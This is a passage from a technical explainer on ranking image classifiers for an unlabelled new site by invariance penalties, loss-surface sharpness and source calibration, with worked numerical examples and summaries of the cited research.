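where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. With more than two sites, one can average over the pairs. Some versions also compare the features' means.

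The IRM penalty is easiest to understand in a two-class task with a candidate that is always equally confident. Let m be the size of its raw output, c = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) its confidence, and a_e its accuracy at site e. As w increases, the log loss changes at a rate of −m(1 − c) on a right answer and mc on a wrong one. The average is

−a_e m(1 − c) + (1 − a_e) m c = m(c − a_e),

which is the raw output times the candidate's overconfidence at that site. If m is 2, its confidence is 88.1%. With accuracies of 90% and 80% at two sites, the gradients are −0.038 and 0.162, and the penalty is 0.028. In this case the penalty is zero only if the candidate's confidence matches its accuracy at every site.

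### Useless models with a penalty of zero

A candidate that gives every photo a 50:50 split between two classes has raw outputs of zero, and scaling them changes nothing, so its IRM penalty is zero. Its risk variance is also zero because its loss is the same everywhere. If it computes the same features for every photo, its CORAL penalty is zero too. More generally, ranking by variance in error rate alone would put a candidate with 50% error at every site ahead of one with errors of 5% and 10%, because the first has no variance.

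The size of a penalty also depends on the scale of the outputs. The next table shows what happens when the raw outputs of the candidate with accuracies of 90% and 80% are multiplied by a constant, which changes none of its answers.

| Raw output m | Confidence | IRM penalty | Risk variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.638 | 0.040 |

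Doubling the outputs from 2 to 4 makes the IRM penalty 23 times as large and the risk variance four times as large. CORAL, like the Fréchet distance, depends on the scale of the features, so doubling every feature makes the CORAL penalty 16 times as large. Candidates trained with different methods or different amounts of label smoothing can therefore have very different penalties for reasons unrelated to how consistently they behave.

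The group could avoid the scale problem by computing the variance of the error rates instead of the losses. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) measures how well a classifier can predict from a model's features which training domain an input came from. Like the classifier-based distance between source and target, this measure avoids the scale problem but gives a perfect score to a model with constant features, so it has to be combined with accuracy.

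### Accuracy minus variation

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose choosing the candidate with the highest value of

source accuracy − r₀ × V,

where V is the variation of the candidate's features between training domains. To compute V, take one feature and one class, say foxes, and compare the feature's distribution at two sites. The total variation distance between the distributions is half the area between their curves, so it runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The feature's variation is the largest such distance over all classes and pairs of sites, and V is the average over all the features. Rescaling a feature does not change this distance.

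The right value of r₀ depends on how much the variation grows at new sites, which nobody can know from the old ones. Ye and colleagues set r₀ to the standard deviation of source accuracy divided by the standard deviation of V, both computed only over candidates within 10 points of the highest source accuracy. One standard deviation of accuracy then counts as much as one standard deviation of V.

Suppose the group has these four candidates:

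| Candidate | Source accuracy | V | Accuracy − 0.2 × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| B | 90% | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| C | 88% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| D | 75% | 0.05 | 0.74 |

D is too weak to be included in calculating r₀. Among the other three, the standard deviations are 0.0163 for accuracy and 0.0816 for V, so the ratio r₀ is 0.2. The group would choose A by source accuracy, but it chooses B by this criterion because A's 2-point lead is smaller than its 4-point penalty for extra variation.

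This way of setting r₀ can go wrong when the good candidates have similar variation. If V were 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46 for A, B and C, r₀ would be 1 and all three would score 0.42, so D would win with 0.70. Even a candidate with constant features and 50% accuracy would beat the three good ones. The published algorithm uses the shortlist to set r₀ but then searches the whole pool, so the group would do better to choose only from the shortlist.

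Ye and colleagues tested the criterion on three image datasets, each with four domains. They used each domain in turn as the target and trained on the other three, for a total of 12 targets. For each target, they trained 200 ResNet-50 networks with ERM and four other methods, including IRM and CORAL. The table gives the average target accuracy of the chosen models.

| Dataset | Chosen by source accuracy | Chosen by accuracy minus variation | Gain in points |
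|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.91% | 86.57% | 1.66 |
| OfficeHome | 67.09% | 68.09% | 1.00 |
| VLCS | 75.69% | 76.32% | 0.63 |

The criterion chose a better model than source accuracy did for nine targets, the same model for two, and a worse model for one, where it lost 0.49 points. This is encouraging because it tests model selection directly, against the right baseline. However, almost three-quarters of the total gain comes from three targets, and each result is a single pick from a single pool. The paper does not give the accuracy of the best model in each pool, so the regret is unknown. All the networks also had the same architecture. In a pool of mixed architectures, V could differ for reasons that have little to do with shortcuts, such as how many of a network's features are constant.

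For a model with a linear final layer, Ye and colleagues bound how much higher the worst loss over all domains can be than the worst loss over the training domains. Their bound uses the largest variation of any weighted combination of features, but the criterion only averages the variation of individual features, so it can miss a change in how features occur together. Suppose two features are each +1 for half the foxes at each site and −1 for the other half. If they always have the same sign at one site and opposite signs at the other, each feature has zero variation on its own, but their sum is always 2 or −2 at the first site and always 0 at the second.

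### How a shortcut can have zero penalty

A candidate can rely entirely on shortcuts and still have an IRM penalty and a risk variance of zero on the training domains. Suppose hares and rabbits are equally common, and one candidate tells them apart by two cues, the ground and the time of day. Within each species, the two cues mislead independently. If both cues indicate the same animal, the candidate chooses it with 97.3% confidence. Otherwise, it gives each animal a 50% probability and guesses. A second candidate uses only the animal's shape and is right on 75% of photos in every domain, with 75% confidence.

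| Site | Ground cue right | Time cue right | Accuracy of shortcut candidate | Accuracy of shape candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First old site | 90% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Second old site | 80% | 90% | 85% | 75% |
| New site | 10% | 10% | 10% | 75% |

At each old site, both cues are right on 72% of photos and both are wrong on 2%. When the cues agree, the shortcut candidate is therefore right on 72/74, or 97.3%, of photos, which exactly matches its confidence. Both it and the shape candidate have zero penalty and zero risk variance, so these measures cannot distinguish them. Source accuracy favours the shortcut candidate, although it is 65 points less accurate than the shape candidate at the new site.

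Feature variation might do better. If the network records the ground and the time as separate features, each has a variation of 0.1 between the old sites. But if it records only how many of the cues point to a hare, that feature has the same distribution at both sites, so its variation is zero.

A third old site where each cue was right only 60% of the time would expose the shortcuts, because the candidate's accuracy there would fall to 60% and its IRM penalty would rise to 0.27. This agrees with a result in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021), which studies data made of reliable features and unreliable ones, whose relationship to the label varies between domains. In the linear case, if the training domains don't outnumber the unreliable features, a model that uses only unreliable features can satisfy IRM's condition and have a lower loss than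 the best model that uses only reliable ones.

With non-linear models, adding training domains may not be enough. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski constructed a model that has a penalty close to zero on the training domains and behaves like the reliable model on nearly all training inputs, but behaves like an ERM model on inputs far from the training inputs. They concluded that, in this setting, IRM and its alternatives do not fundamentally improve on ERM.

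In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath and colleagues (2021) object to the practical penalty itself because it only shows whether scaling all of a model's outputs by one number would lower the loss at a site. A model can meet this condition while still using a shortcut, since the condition is much weaker than having the same best classifier at every site. They showed this on very simple problems with two cues and unlimited data, and found that the penalty is even less reliable with limited data.

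These results show what can happen, and experiments on coloured digits, a standard test for shortcuts, show something similar. Colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains and 10% of the time in the target. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports 10.2% target accuracy for networks trained with either the IRM or the V-REx penalty, and 10.0% for ERM. A network that used only the digit's shape would get about 75%. Galstyan and colleagues found that most methods failed on this dataset because the features they learned were invariant only on the training domains.

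They found a different failure on Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals. Features became more alike across all the hospitals, including unseen ones, but less useful for classifying images from the unseen ones. *ERM++* (2023) gives a likely reason. A model trained for invariance can learn to ignore signals that matter in a new domain. The group could therefore find that the candidate with the most similar features across sites is the one whose features contain the least information about the animals.

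### How many training domains, and how different

Proponents of invariance methods do not claim that any two training domains are enough. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance on the training domains extends to all related domains if the number of training domains exceeds

d − r + d/r,

where d is the number of input features and r is the rank of the model's representation, which is roughly how many independent features it keeps. With ten inputs and a rank of five, that means at least eight domains. The domains must also differ enough that none merely repeats the information in the others.

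Ye and colleagues express the need for variety through an expansion function, which gives the largest variation a feature can have across all domains for a given variation across the training domains. For the coloured digits it is a simple multiple:

largest difference in colour reliability over all domains / largest difference over the training domains.

With training domains at 90% and 80% and a target at 10%, the multiple is 80/10 = 8, so a feature with a variation of 0.05 on the training domains could have an overall variation of up to 0.40. With training domains at 90% and 50%, the multiple is 80/40 = 2 and the limit is 0.10. If colour were equally reliable in both training domains, the denominator would be zero and the training data could not reveal this variation. This would happen if hares stood on snow equally often at every old site.

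The range of the training domains also matters for a criterion from Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*. It is meant for choosing a training method. With N training domains, one trains the method N times, leaving out a different domain each time, and measures its error on the domain left out. The method with the lowest value of

worst error + (worst error − best error)/(N − 2)

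wins. Suppose colour is right on 90%, 85% and 80% of images in three training domains. A method that learns colour then has errors of 10%, 15% and 20%, and scores 20 + 10 = 30. One that learns shape has an error of 25% everywhere and scores 25, so it wins. Choosing by worst error alone would select colour, and choosing by the gap alone could select a method that guesses at random.

But if colour gave the right label on 90%, 88% and 86% of images, the method that learns colour would score 14 + 4 = 18 and win. It would also win, with a score of 22.5, if there were six training domains spread between 80% and 90%, because the gap would then count for only a quarter as much. This is reasonable if new domains come from the same distribution as the training domains, as the criterion assumes, because six domains then give a good idea of the worst case. A target that reverses the shortcut breaks that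 assumption, however many training domains there are.

Hwang and colleagues compared their criterion with the average error on held-out domains, the measure most studies use. Their criterion agreed better with the true worst-case error in all 12 versions of a coloured-digits dataset, and did better on more realistic images. However, the shifts were artificial, made by adding colour or corruptions, and the worst error over many domains is not the same as accuracy at the one site the group cares about.

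### Twelve thousand ERM models

In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) studied which measurable properties predict how well ordinary models do on an unseen domain. They trained about 12,000 networks with ERM on rotated digits (RotatedMNIST), PACS and VLCS, varying settings such as the learning rate. They computed 40 measures, which did not include the IRM penalty or V-REx's risk variance. Most of the measures use unlabelled target inputs, which a comparison of training domains would not.

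The table gives rank correlations with target error among models trained on the same domains, averaged over targets. The last column adds source error, using one regression formula for all the datasets.

| Measure | Alone | Combined with source error |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of predictions on the target | 0.734 | 0.777 |
| Source error | 0.712 | – |
| Entropy of predictions on the source | 0.598 | 0.712 |
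| Fisher alignment | 0.441 | 0.092 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.420 | 0.762 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.283 | 0.560 |
| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 |
| Difference in feature means and covariances | 0.100 | 0.733 |

Fisher alignment compares the weights a model is most sensitive to on source and target inputs. The Jacobian norm measures how much a model's outputs change when the input changes slightly.

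Target entropy did slightly better than source error overall, but only because of the rotated digits, where its correlation was 0.853 against 0.744 for source error. Source error ranked the models better on the two photo datasets, with correlations of 0.732 against 0.662 on PACS and 0.625 against 0.557 on VLCS. The Jacobian norm's correlation varied even more, from 0.83 on the digits to about zero on the other two datasets.

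Differences between domains predicted target error poorly. The difference in means and covariances, which is similar to CORAL but compares source with target, had a correlation of only 0.100. Source error alone had a correlation of 0.712, but adding a classifier-based divergence directly to it reduced this to 0.028, so variation in the divergence must have outweighed variation in source error. Ye and colleagues' r₀ is meant to prevent this kind of imbalance. One version of the full bound from Ben-David and colleagues had a correlation of 0.496, but this fell to 0.136 without the term for the best single classifier, and computing that term requires target labels.

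A model can also do well on a target domain whose features look very different from those of the source. Vedantam and colleagues illustrate this with two classes separated by a horizontal line. If all the target points lie to the right of the source points, a classifier can easily tell the two domains apart, but the same line still separates the classes in both. A penalty for differences between domains would count against this model even though its predictions transfer perfectly.

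Some of the correlations in the table are also better than a user without target labels could achieve. Vedantam and colleagues used those labels both to fit the regressions and to reverse the sign of any measure that correlated negatively with target error. The path norm, a measure of weight size, had a correlation of 0.390 after this reversal. Larger norms actually went with lower error, the opposite of what theory suggests, so someone relying on the theory would have ranked those models backwards.

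*An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* repeats its analysis in an appendix on 3,000 VLCS models trained with CORAL. Most measures worked about as well as before, but the two feature distances in the table and the Jacobian-based measures did not. A pool that mixes ERM models with models trained for invariance could therefore be harder to rank by feature distance than either group alone.

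## Flatness of the loss surface

Invariance penalties need labelled photos from several sites. If all the conservation group's old photos come from one site, the group can still measure a candidate's sharpness using only its weights and the training data. Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Ranking by flatness means preferring the candidate whose loss rises least.

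A network's training loss can be pictured as a surface with one height for each setting of the weights, and training moves the weights to a low point on it. The loss on the new site's photos forms a second surface over the same weights. If the second surface is the first one shifted sideways, the trained weights are no longer at a low point, and their loss is higher if the sides are steeper.

Suppose a model has one weight w, and its training loss near the minimum w₀ is ½h(w − w₀)², where h is the curvature. If the target loss surface is the same curve moved by a distance s, the target loss at w₀ is ½hs². For s = 0.2, this is 0.02 for a flat candidate with h = 1 and 0.2 for a sharp one with h = 10.

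Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, point out that nothing justifies assuming a sideways move. If the target loss is the training loss plus some other function g(w), the loss at w₀ rises by g(w₀), whatever the curvature. For example, a candidate that tells hares from rabbits by the ground they sit on may have a very flat minimum, because it can still distinguish snow from grass after small changes to its weights. At a site where the hares sit on grass, its loss is high across the whole flat region.

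Even if both candidates' surfaces move sideways, they may move by different distances. The flat candidate above has a loss of 0.5 if its surface moves by 1, which is more than the sharp candidate's 0.2.

### Average-case and worst-case sharpness

Write L(w) for the training loss and δ for a small change to all the weights. Average-case sharpness is the average rise in loss under random changes with standard deviation ρ:

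E[L(w + δ)] − L(w).

Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise that any change of length at most ρ can cause:

max L(w + δ) − L(w), over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

For small ρ, average-case and worst-case sharpness both depend on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Average-case sharpness is about ρ²/2 times its trace, which adds up the curvature in all directions. At a minimum, worst-case sharpness is about ρ²/2 times its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the most curved direction. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, worst-case sharpness mostly measures the remaining slope.

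### Two weights and one prediction

For example, a network with two weights, u and v, might predict u × v × x when the right answer is always x. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is (uv − 1)², which is zero whenever uv = 1. The table compares two networks with zero loss.

| | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | x | x |
| Loss after adding 0.01 to v | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
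| Trace of the Hessian, 2(u² + v²) | 4 | 200.02 |
| Loss after raising v by 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Adaptive version of the trace, 4(uv)² | 4 | 4 |

The two networks give the same answer to every input, but the second is 50 times as sharp. The largest eigenvalue here equals the trace, so the worst-case version has the same problem. The same can happen in larger networks. If a hidden unit uses ReLU, a common activation function, doubling the weights into it and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. As *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the shape of the loss surface therefore depends on both the predictor and how the network represents it.

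Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021, fixes this by changing each weight in proportion to its size. A 1% change in v is 0.01 in the first network and 0.001 in the second, and it raises the loss by the same amount in both.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the outputs. In a two-class task with log loss, a candidate with raw output m and confidence p has a curvature of m²p(1 − p) under proportional changes to m. The curvature is 0.42 for m = 2 and 0.02 for m = 8, so multiplying every output by four makes the candidate look about 20 times as flat without changing its answers. Logit normalisation removes this effect by dividing each input's raw outputs by their standard deviation over the classes before computing the loss.

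### Three pools of pretrained models

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts accuracy on both source and shifted data. They mostly used the worst-case version, averaged over small batches of training images. The table gives Kendall's correlation between sharpness and error, so a positive value means flatter models tended to be more accurate.

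| Test images | 56 vision transformers, normalised | Same models, raw outputs | 72 CLIP models, normalised | Same models, raw outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (source) | 0.08 | −0.42 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.08 | −0.42 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.09 | −0.27 | −0.39 | −0.51 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.09 | −0.27 | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.07 | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| ObjectNet | 0.03 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.51 |

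The 56 vision transformers have the same architecture but different training settings, and their ImageNet errors range from 21.8% to 37.2%, which is wide enough that a useful proxy should order them easily. Normalised sharpness did no better than chance, since a random order of 56 models typically gives a correlation of about 0.09, positive or negative. It mainly separated models trained with dropout or stochastic depth (which skips random layers during training) from those trained without, and accuracy did not differ between the two groups in the same way. When sharpness was computed from raw outputs instead, the flattest models tended to be the worst.

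One version of sharpness, average-case sharpness with normalised outputs, did work on this pool, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.46 on all six test sets. But its correlations were all between −0.25 and −0.06 for vision transformers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The group could not tell without target labels which of these cases its own pool resembled.

The second pool consists of CLIP and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. In this pool, flatter models did worse on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, so choosing the flattest model would probably have been worse than choosing one at random on these sets.

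The third pool contains 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random seed differed. All 50 are about equally accurate on MNLI, but on one part of HANS, a test of whether models rely on shallow cues such as shared words, their accuracy varied from 5% to 55%. Source accuracy cannot separate these models, so a working proxy would be especially useful. At the radius used for the main comparison, the correlation between worst-case sharpness and error did not exceed 0.04 on any test set and was between −0.24 and −0.07 on the three parts of HANS.

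Sharpness also predicted target error only weakly among the ERM networks of Vedantam and colleagues. Researchers continue to propose new definitions. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a strong correlation with generalisation for a measure that, like adaptive sharpness, is unaffected by rescaling the weights. But success on source data would not be enough for the conservation group, because among the CLIP models, sharpness with raw outputs had a correlation of 0.20 on ImageNet but −0.58 on ImageNet-A.

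### Sharpness as a record of the learning rate

The learning rate, the size of the steps taken in training, explains much of this. On the curve ½hw², which has curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and w moves away from the minimum. A high learning rate therefore prevents training from settling in sharp minima. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also falls as the learning rate rises, both in the CLIP pool and among networks they trained on CIFAR-10. Jastrzębski and colleagues linked sharpness to the ratio of learning rate to batch size in 2017, according to *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025).

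High learning rates often help when a network trains from scratch. They also produce flatter minima, so flatter networks often perform better. Fine-tuning can reverse this. CLIP learned its features from a much larger dataset than ImageNet, and those features cope better with shifts. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate changes them more, which lowers accuracy on shifted data but still produces a flatter minimum. Because sharpness tracks the learning rate in both cases, measuring sharpness may add little if the group knows how each candidate was trained.

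The same problem appears on a smaller scale in CIFAR-10 networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers, and compared those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, flatter networks were clearly more accurate. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between flatness and accuracy was only 0.30 with normalised outputs and −0.36 with raw outputs. For the transformers, the correlations were −0.20 and −0.68. Flatness might therefore help to choose between runs of one training recipe, but not between recipes.

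### The right measure depends on the data

A simple regression model studied by Andriushchenko and colleagues shows why no single definition of sharpness could work for every dataset. Each coefficient in the model is a product of two weights, β_i = u_i v_i. With suitable scaling and a simplifying assumption about the inputs, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, Σ|β_i|, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute value, max|β_i|.

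For solutions with coefficients (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), average-case sharpness is 3 and 4, so it favours the first, while worst-case sharpness is 3 and 1, so it favours the second. The first kind of solution is more likely to be right if only a few inputs affect the answer, and the second if all of them do. The user therefore needs to know which kind of data they have to choose the right definition.

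In an experiment with 200 such models on a task where 90% of the true coefficients were zero, the average-case measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss. The average-case and worst-case measures could rank the models in opposite orders. For a vision transformer on real photos, nobody knows which measure corresponds to the sum.

All these comparisons are also between models with the same architecture and training points. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that changing the architecture, width or depth changes the loss surface, so the geometric argument for flatness does not apply across such models. If the conservation group has a ResNet and a vision transformer, it cannot meaningfully compare them by sharpness.

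### Training methods that seek flat minima

The best evidence for flatness comes from training. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages a network's weights over every training step from when the loss on held-out source data stops falling until it begins to rise. On PACS, the averaged network had a flatter minimum than networks from ERM, ordinary weight averaging, or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to have a low loss even after a small, harmful change to its weights.

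The table gives accuracy on unseen domains, in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | Best earlier method | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 86.6 | 88.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 68.7 | 70.6 |
| TerraIncognita (camera traps) | 46.1 | 48.6 | 50.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 43.6 | 46.5 |
| Average | 63.3 | 65.3 | 66.9 |

SWAD outperformed ERM on all five datasets, with a gain of 3.9 points on the camera-trap photos. This is good evidence that the group should consider training its candidates with SWAD, but the comparison does not test whether the flattest of several finished candidates is the most accurate.

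Cha and colleagues also prove an upper bound on target error, assuming that one labelling rule holds in every domain. The bound is the sum of the highest training loss within a distance γ of the weights, half the average divergence between the training domains and the target, and a term for sampling noise. The divergence is the same for every candidate and can easily make the bound useless. If some rule picks out 90% of the new photos and only 10% of those from each old site, the divergence term is at least 0.8, so the bound on error is at least 80% however flat the minimum is.

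Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, derive a bound that treats small shifts more generously. They divide the possible labelled inputs into cells. If a model's loss varies by at most ε within any cell, then, apart from sampling noise,

target loss ≤ training loss + M × d + 2ε,

where M is the largest possible loss and d adds up the differences between the share of source data and the share of target data in each cell. A shift that only moves photos around within their cells leaves d at zero. For networks with one hidden layer and random, fixed first-layer weights, Zou and colleagues prove that ε has an upper limit that falls as the minimum gets flatter. Their measure of sharpness multiplies the trace of the Hessian by the squared size of the trained weights.

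Flatness therefore matters when the new photos differ slightly from the old ones, for instance because the camera makes them a little darker. It does not protect against a shift between cells. Suppose hares on snow, hares on grass, rabbits on snow and rabbits on grass occupy four separate cells. If the source contains only hares on snow and rabbits on grass, in equal numbers, and the target contains only the other two groups, d is 2, its largest possible value.

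### Why seeking flatness can help when measuring it does not

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied a task without distribution shift that was simple enough that they could find the flattest networks exactly. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of the first two values. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and compared four versions of a two-layer network.

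| Network | Does every flattest solution generalise? | Did SAM generalise in experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A network with bias terms, which are constants added to the hidden units' inputs, can memorise the training set by giving each example its own hidden unit. Such a network gets every unseen input wrong, yet no other network that fits the training data is flatter. Another network is equally flat and gets every input right, so a ranking by sharpness would tie the two.

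The layer-normalisation result is more surprising because SAM found flattest solutions that generalise well, even though others generalise poorly. Wen and colleagues conclude that SAM must benefit from something besides low sharpness, though they do not know what. A training method follows one path through the possible networks, and that path may avoid the bad flat solutions, but a sharpness score does not measure the path.

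SWAD's success may also have causes other than flatness. Averaging weights lowers sharpness, but it may improve the network in other ways, and SWAD uses held-out source data to choose which weights to average. Its comparison with ERM also keeps the architecture and training data the same, whereas candidate models can differ in learning rate, augmentation and pretraining. Those differences can easily outweigh any benefit of flatness.

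### Geometry of the features instead of the weights

A more recent source-only score looks at the shape of a network's features on labelled source data. Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026), in *TopoGeoScore*, take 100 validation images per class and scale each image's features to length one, which removes one of the scale problems that affect sharpness. They then link two images of the same class if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbours, and compute three properties of the resulting networks of links:

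- global complexity, from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links;
- local regularity, from whether the neighbourhoods of two linked images lie closer together than the images themselves;
- topological defects, such as loops and disconnected pieces.

The score is a weighted sum of these and of two terms for disagreement between the global and local measures. A lower score should mean a more robust model. The method learns the weights without target data, by requiring the score to stay nearly the same when it rotates the features or adds slight noise to them, and to get worse when it shuffles the labels or features.

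The main test used 21 checkpoints from a single ResNet-18 training run on CIFAR-10, saved every ten epochs (passes through the training data). On CIFAR-10.1, the score's rank correlation with accuracy was −0.945, and the checkpoint it ranked first was the most accurate, at 89.75%. Global complexity alone had a correlation of −0.913 and ranked the same checkpoint first. On synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10, the full score's correlation was −0.641 over 105 combinations of checkpoint and severity. This probably understates how well it ranked checkpoints at any one severity, because accuracy changes with severity but a score computed only from source data does not.

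Choosing among checkpoints from one training run is an easy version of ranking models under distribution shift. The local measure alone picked a checkpoint with only 71.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, so some checkpoints were far behind the best, and source accuracy would probably have identified them too. The main comparisons are between TopoGeoScore and its own components, not between TopoGeoScore and source accuracy. The other tests used six checkpoints from fine-tuning one image network, five variants of that network on corrupted ImageNet images, five language models on HANS, and two runs of a network for classifying research papers, with 21 checkpoints each.

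The choice of checkpoint also depended on how the method learned its weights. When Hazratian and colleagues stopped requiring the score to stay stable under harmless changes to the features, the correlation on the CIFAR-10 corruptions improved slightly, from −0.641 to −0.645, but regret rose from 0 to 22 points.

Hazratian and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot detect a shift that does not show in the source features. A candidate that recognises hares by the snow may group the old photos of hares neatly, because nearly all of them show snow. The score could then rank it above a candidate that relies on the animal's shape, which varies with pose and distance.

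## Calibration on source data

The conservation group can also check whether a candidate's confidence on the old photos matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated candidate is right on about 80% of the photos where it is 80% confident, and likewise at other confidence levels. This check needs labelled old photos but nothing from the new site.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the labelled photos into bins by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

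ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|,

where n_m is the number of photos in bin m and n is the total. Here is the calculation for the fox classifier and its ten old photos from the ATC example, using three bins of equal width.

| Confidence | Photos | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference, in points | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–66.7% | 2 | 0% | 57.5% | 57.5 | 11.5 |
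| 66.7–83.3% | 2 | 100% | 75% | 25 | 5.0 |
| 83.3–100% | 6 | 83.3% | 93% | 9.7 | 5.8 |

The ECE is 22.3 points. Overall, the candidate is overconfident by only 12.3 points, because its underconfidence in the middle bin partly offsets its overconfidence in the other two. With so few photos, the ECE also depends heavily on the choice of bins. If they end at 70%, 90% and 100% instead, it is 15.7 points.

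Source calibration could be useful in two ways. Candidates that are well calibrated on the old photos might be more accurate on the new ones, in which case the group could rank them by source ECE. Or they might stay well calibrated on the new photos, in which case the group could rank them by mean confidence on those photos.

### Perfect calibration at any accuracy

Temperature scaling is a strong argument against ranking models by expected calibration error (ECE). Practitioners usually choose the temperature that minimizes average log loss on labelled source data. Suppose two candidate models for a two-class task each have constant confidence across all photos.

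| | Source accuracy | Confidence | ECE, in points | Temperature | Confidence after scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 90% | 98% | 8 | 1.77 | 90% | 0 |
| Candidate B | 80% | 82% | 2 | 1.09 | 80% | 0 |

Before scaling, B has the lower ECE although it is 10 points less accurate on the source. After scaling, the two have the same ECE. Scaling changes none of their answers, so it cannot change their accuracy on the source or at the new site. Even a candidate that assigns each class a probability of 50% for every photo has an ECE of zero if the two classes are equally common.

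Real networks usually have some ECE left after temperature scaling. One temperature cannot fully correct a network that is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, as the fox classifier is. The remaining ECE reflects the shape of this mismatch and is a weak indicator of how many photos the network gets right.

The unscaled ECE may still reflect how a model was trained. Label smoothing and mixup lower confidence, and long training after a network has fitted its labels usually raises it. If these choices also affect target accuracy, ECE could correlate with accuracy in a particular pool, much as sharpness does through the learning rate. But the group may already know how it trained each candidate, in which case ECE may add little.

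### Whether calibration survives a shift

Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that models were much less well calibrated under distribution shift, according to *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022). In 2021, Minderer and colleagues revisited this with the leading image classifiers of the time and studied how calibration was related to accuracy.

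*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compares older and current image classifiers on synthetic corruptions and real shifts. The older models' ECE rose under shift. The current models tended to be underconfident on source data, and their ECE fell substantially under shift.

This makes sense if a shift lowers accuracy more than confidence. An underconfident model then moves towards good calibration, while a well-calibrated one becomes overconfident. Suppose two candidates are equally accurate and each is equally confident about every photo:

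| | Accuracy, source → target | Confidence, source → target | ECE, source → target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older network | 90% → 75% | 90% → 85% | 0 → 10 |
| Newer network | 90% → 75% | 80% → 75% | 10 → 0 |

The candidate with the better source calibration has the worse target calibration, so in a pool that mixes generations of models, the group cannot rely on source ECE even to predict target ECE. There are also exceptions within a generation, such as ConvNeXt, a current model that stayed underconfident even under severe shifts.

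Temperature scaling on source data does not fix miscalibration under distribution shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on models for satellite images, with added cloud as one of the shifts. For one model under fairly heavy cloud, scaling changed the ECE from 40.0 to 40.3 points. The temperature was fitted on clear images, so it could not correct for the effect of clouds on the model's confidence.

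Averaging several separately trained classifiers reduced the error but left much of it. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes conflicting evidence on whether such ensembles are better calibrated than their members. Replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process, which is less certain about inputs far from its training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. Accuracy stayed about the same, so target calibration can improve substantially without accuracy improving.

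Good target calibration would still help the group, because a candidate's overconfidence gap cannot exceed its ECE. If every candidate had a target ECE of at most 5 points, the one with the highest mean confidence would be at most 10 points less accurate than the best candidate. But the group cannot measure target ECE without labels.

### Calibration at every training site

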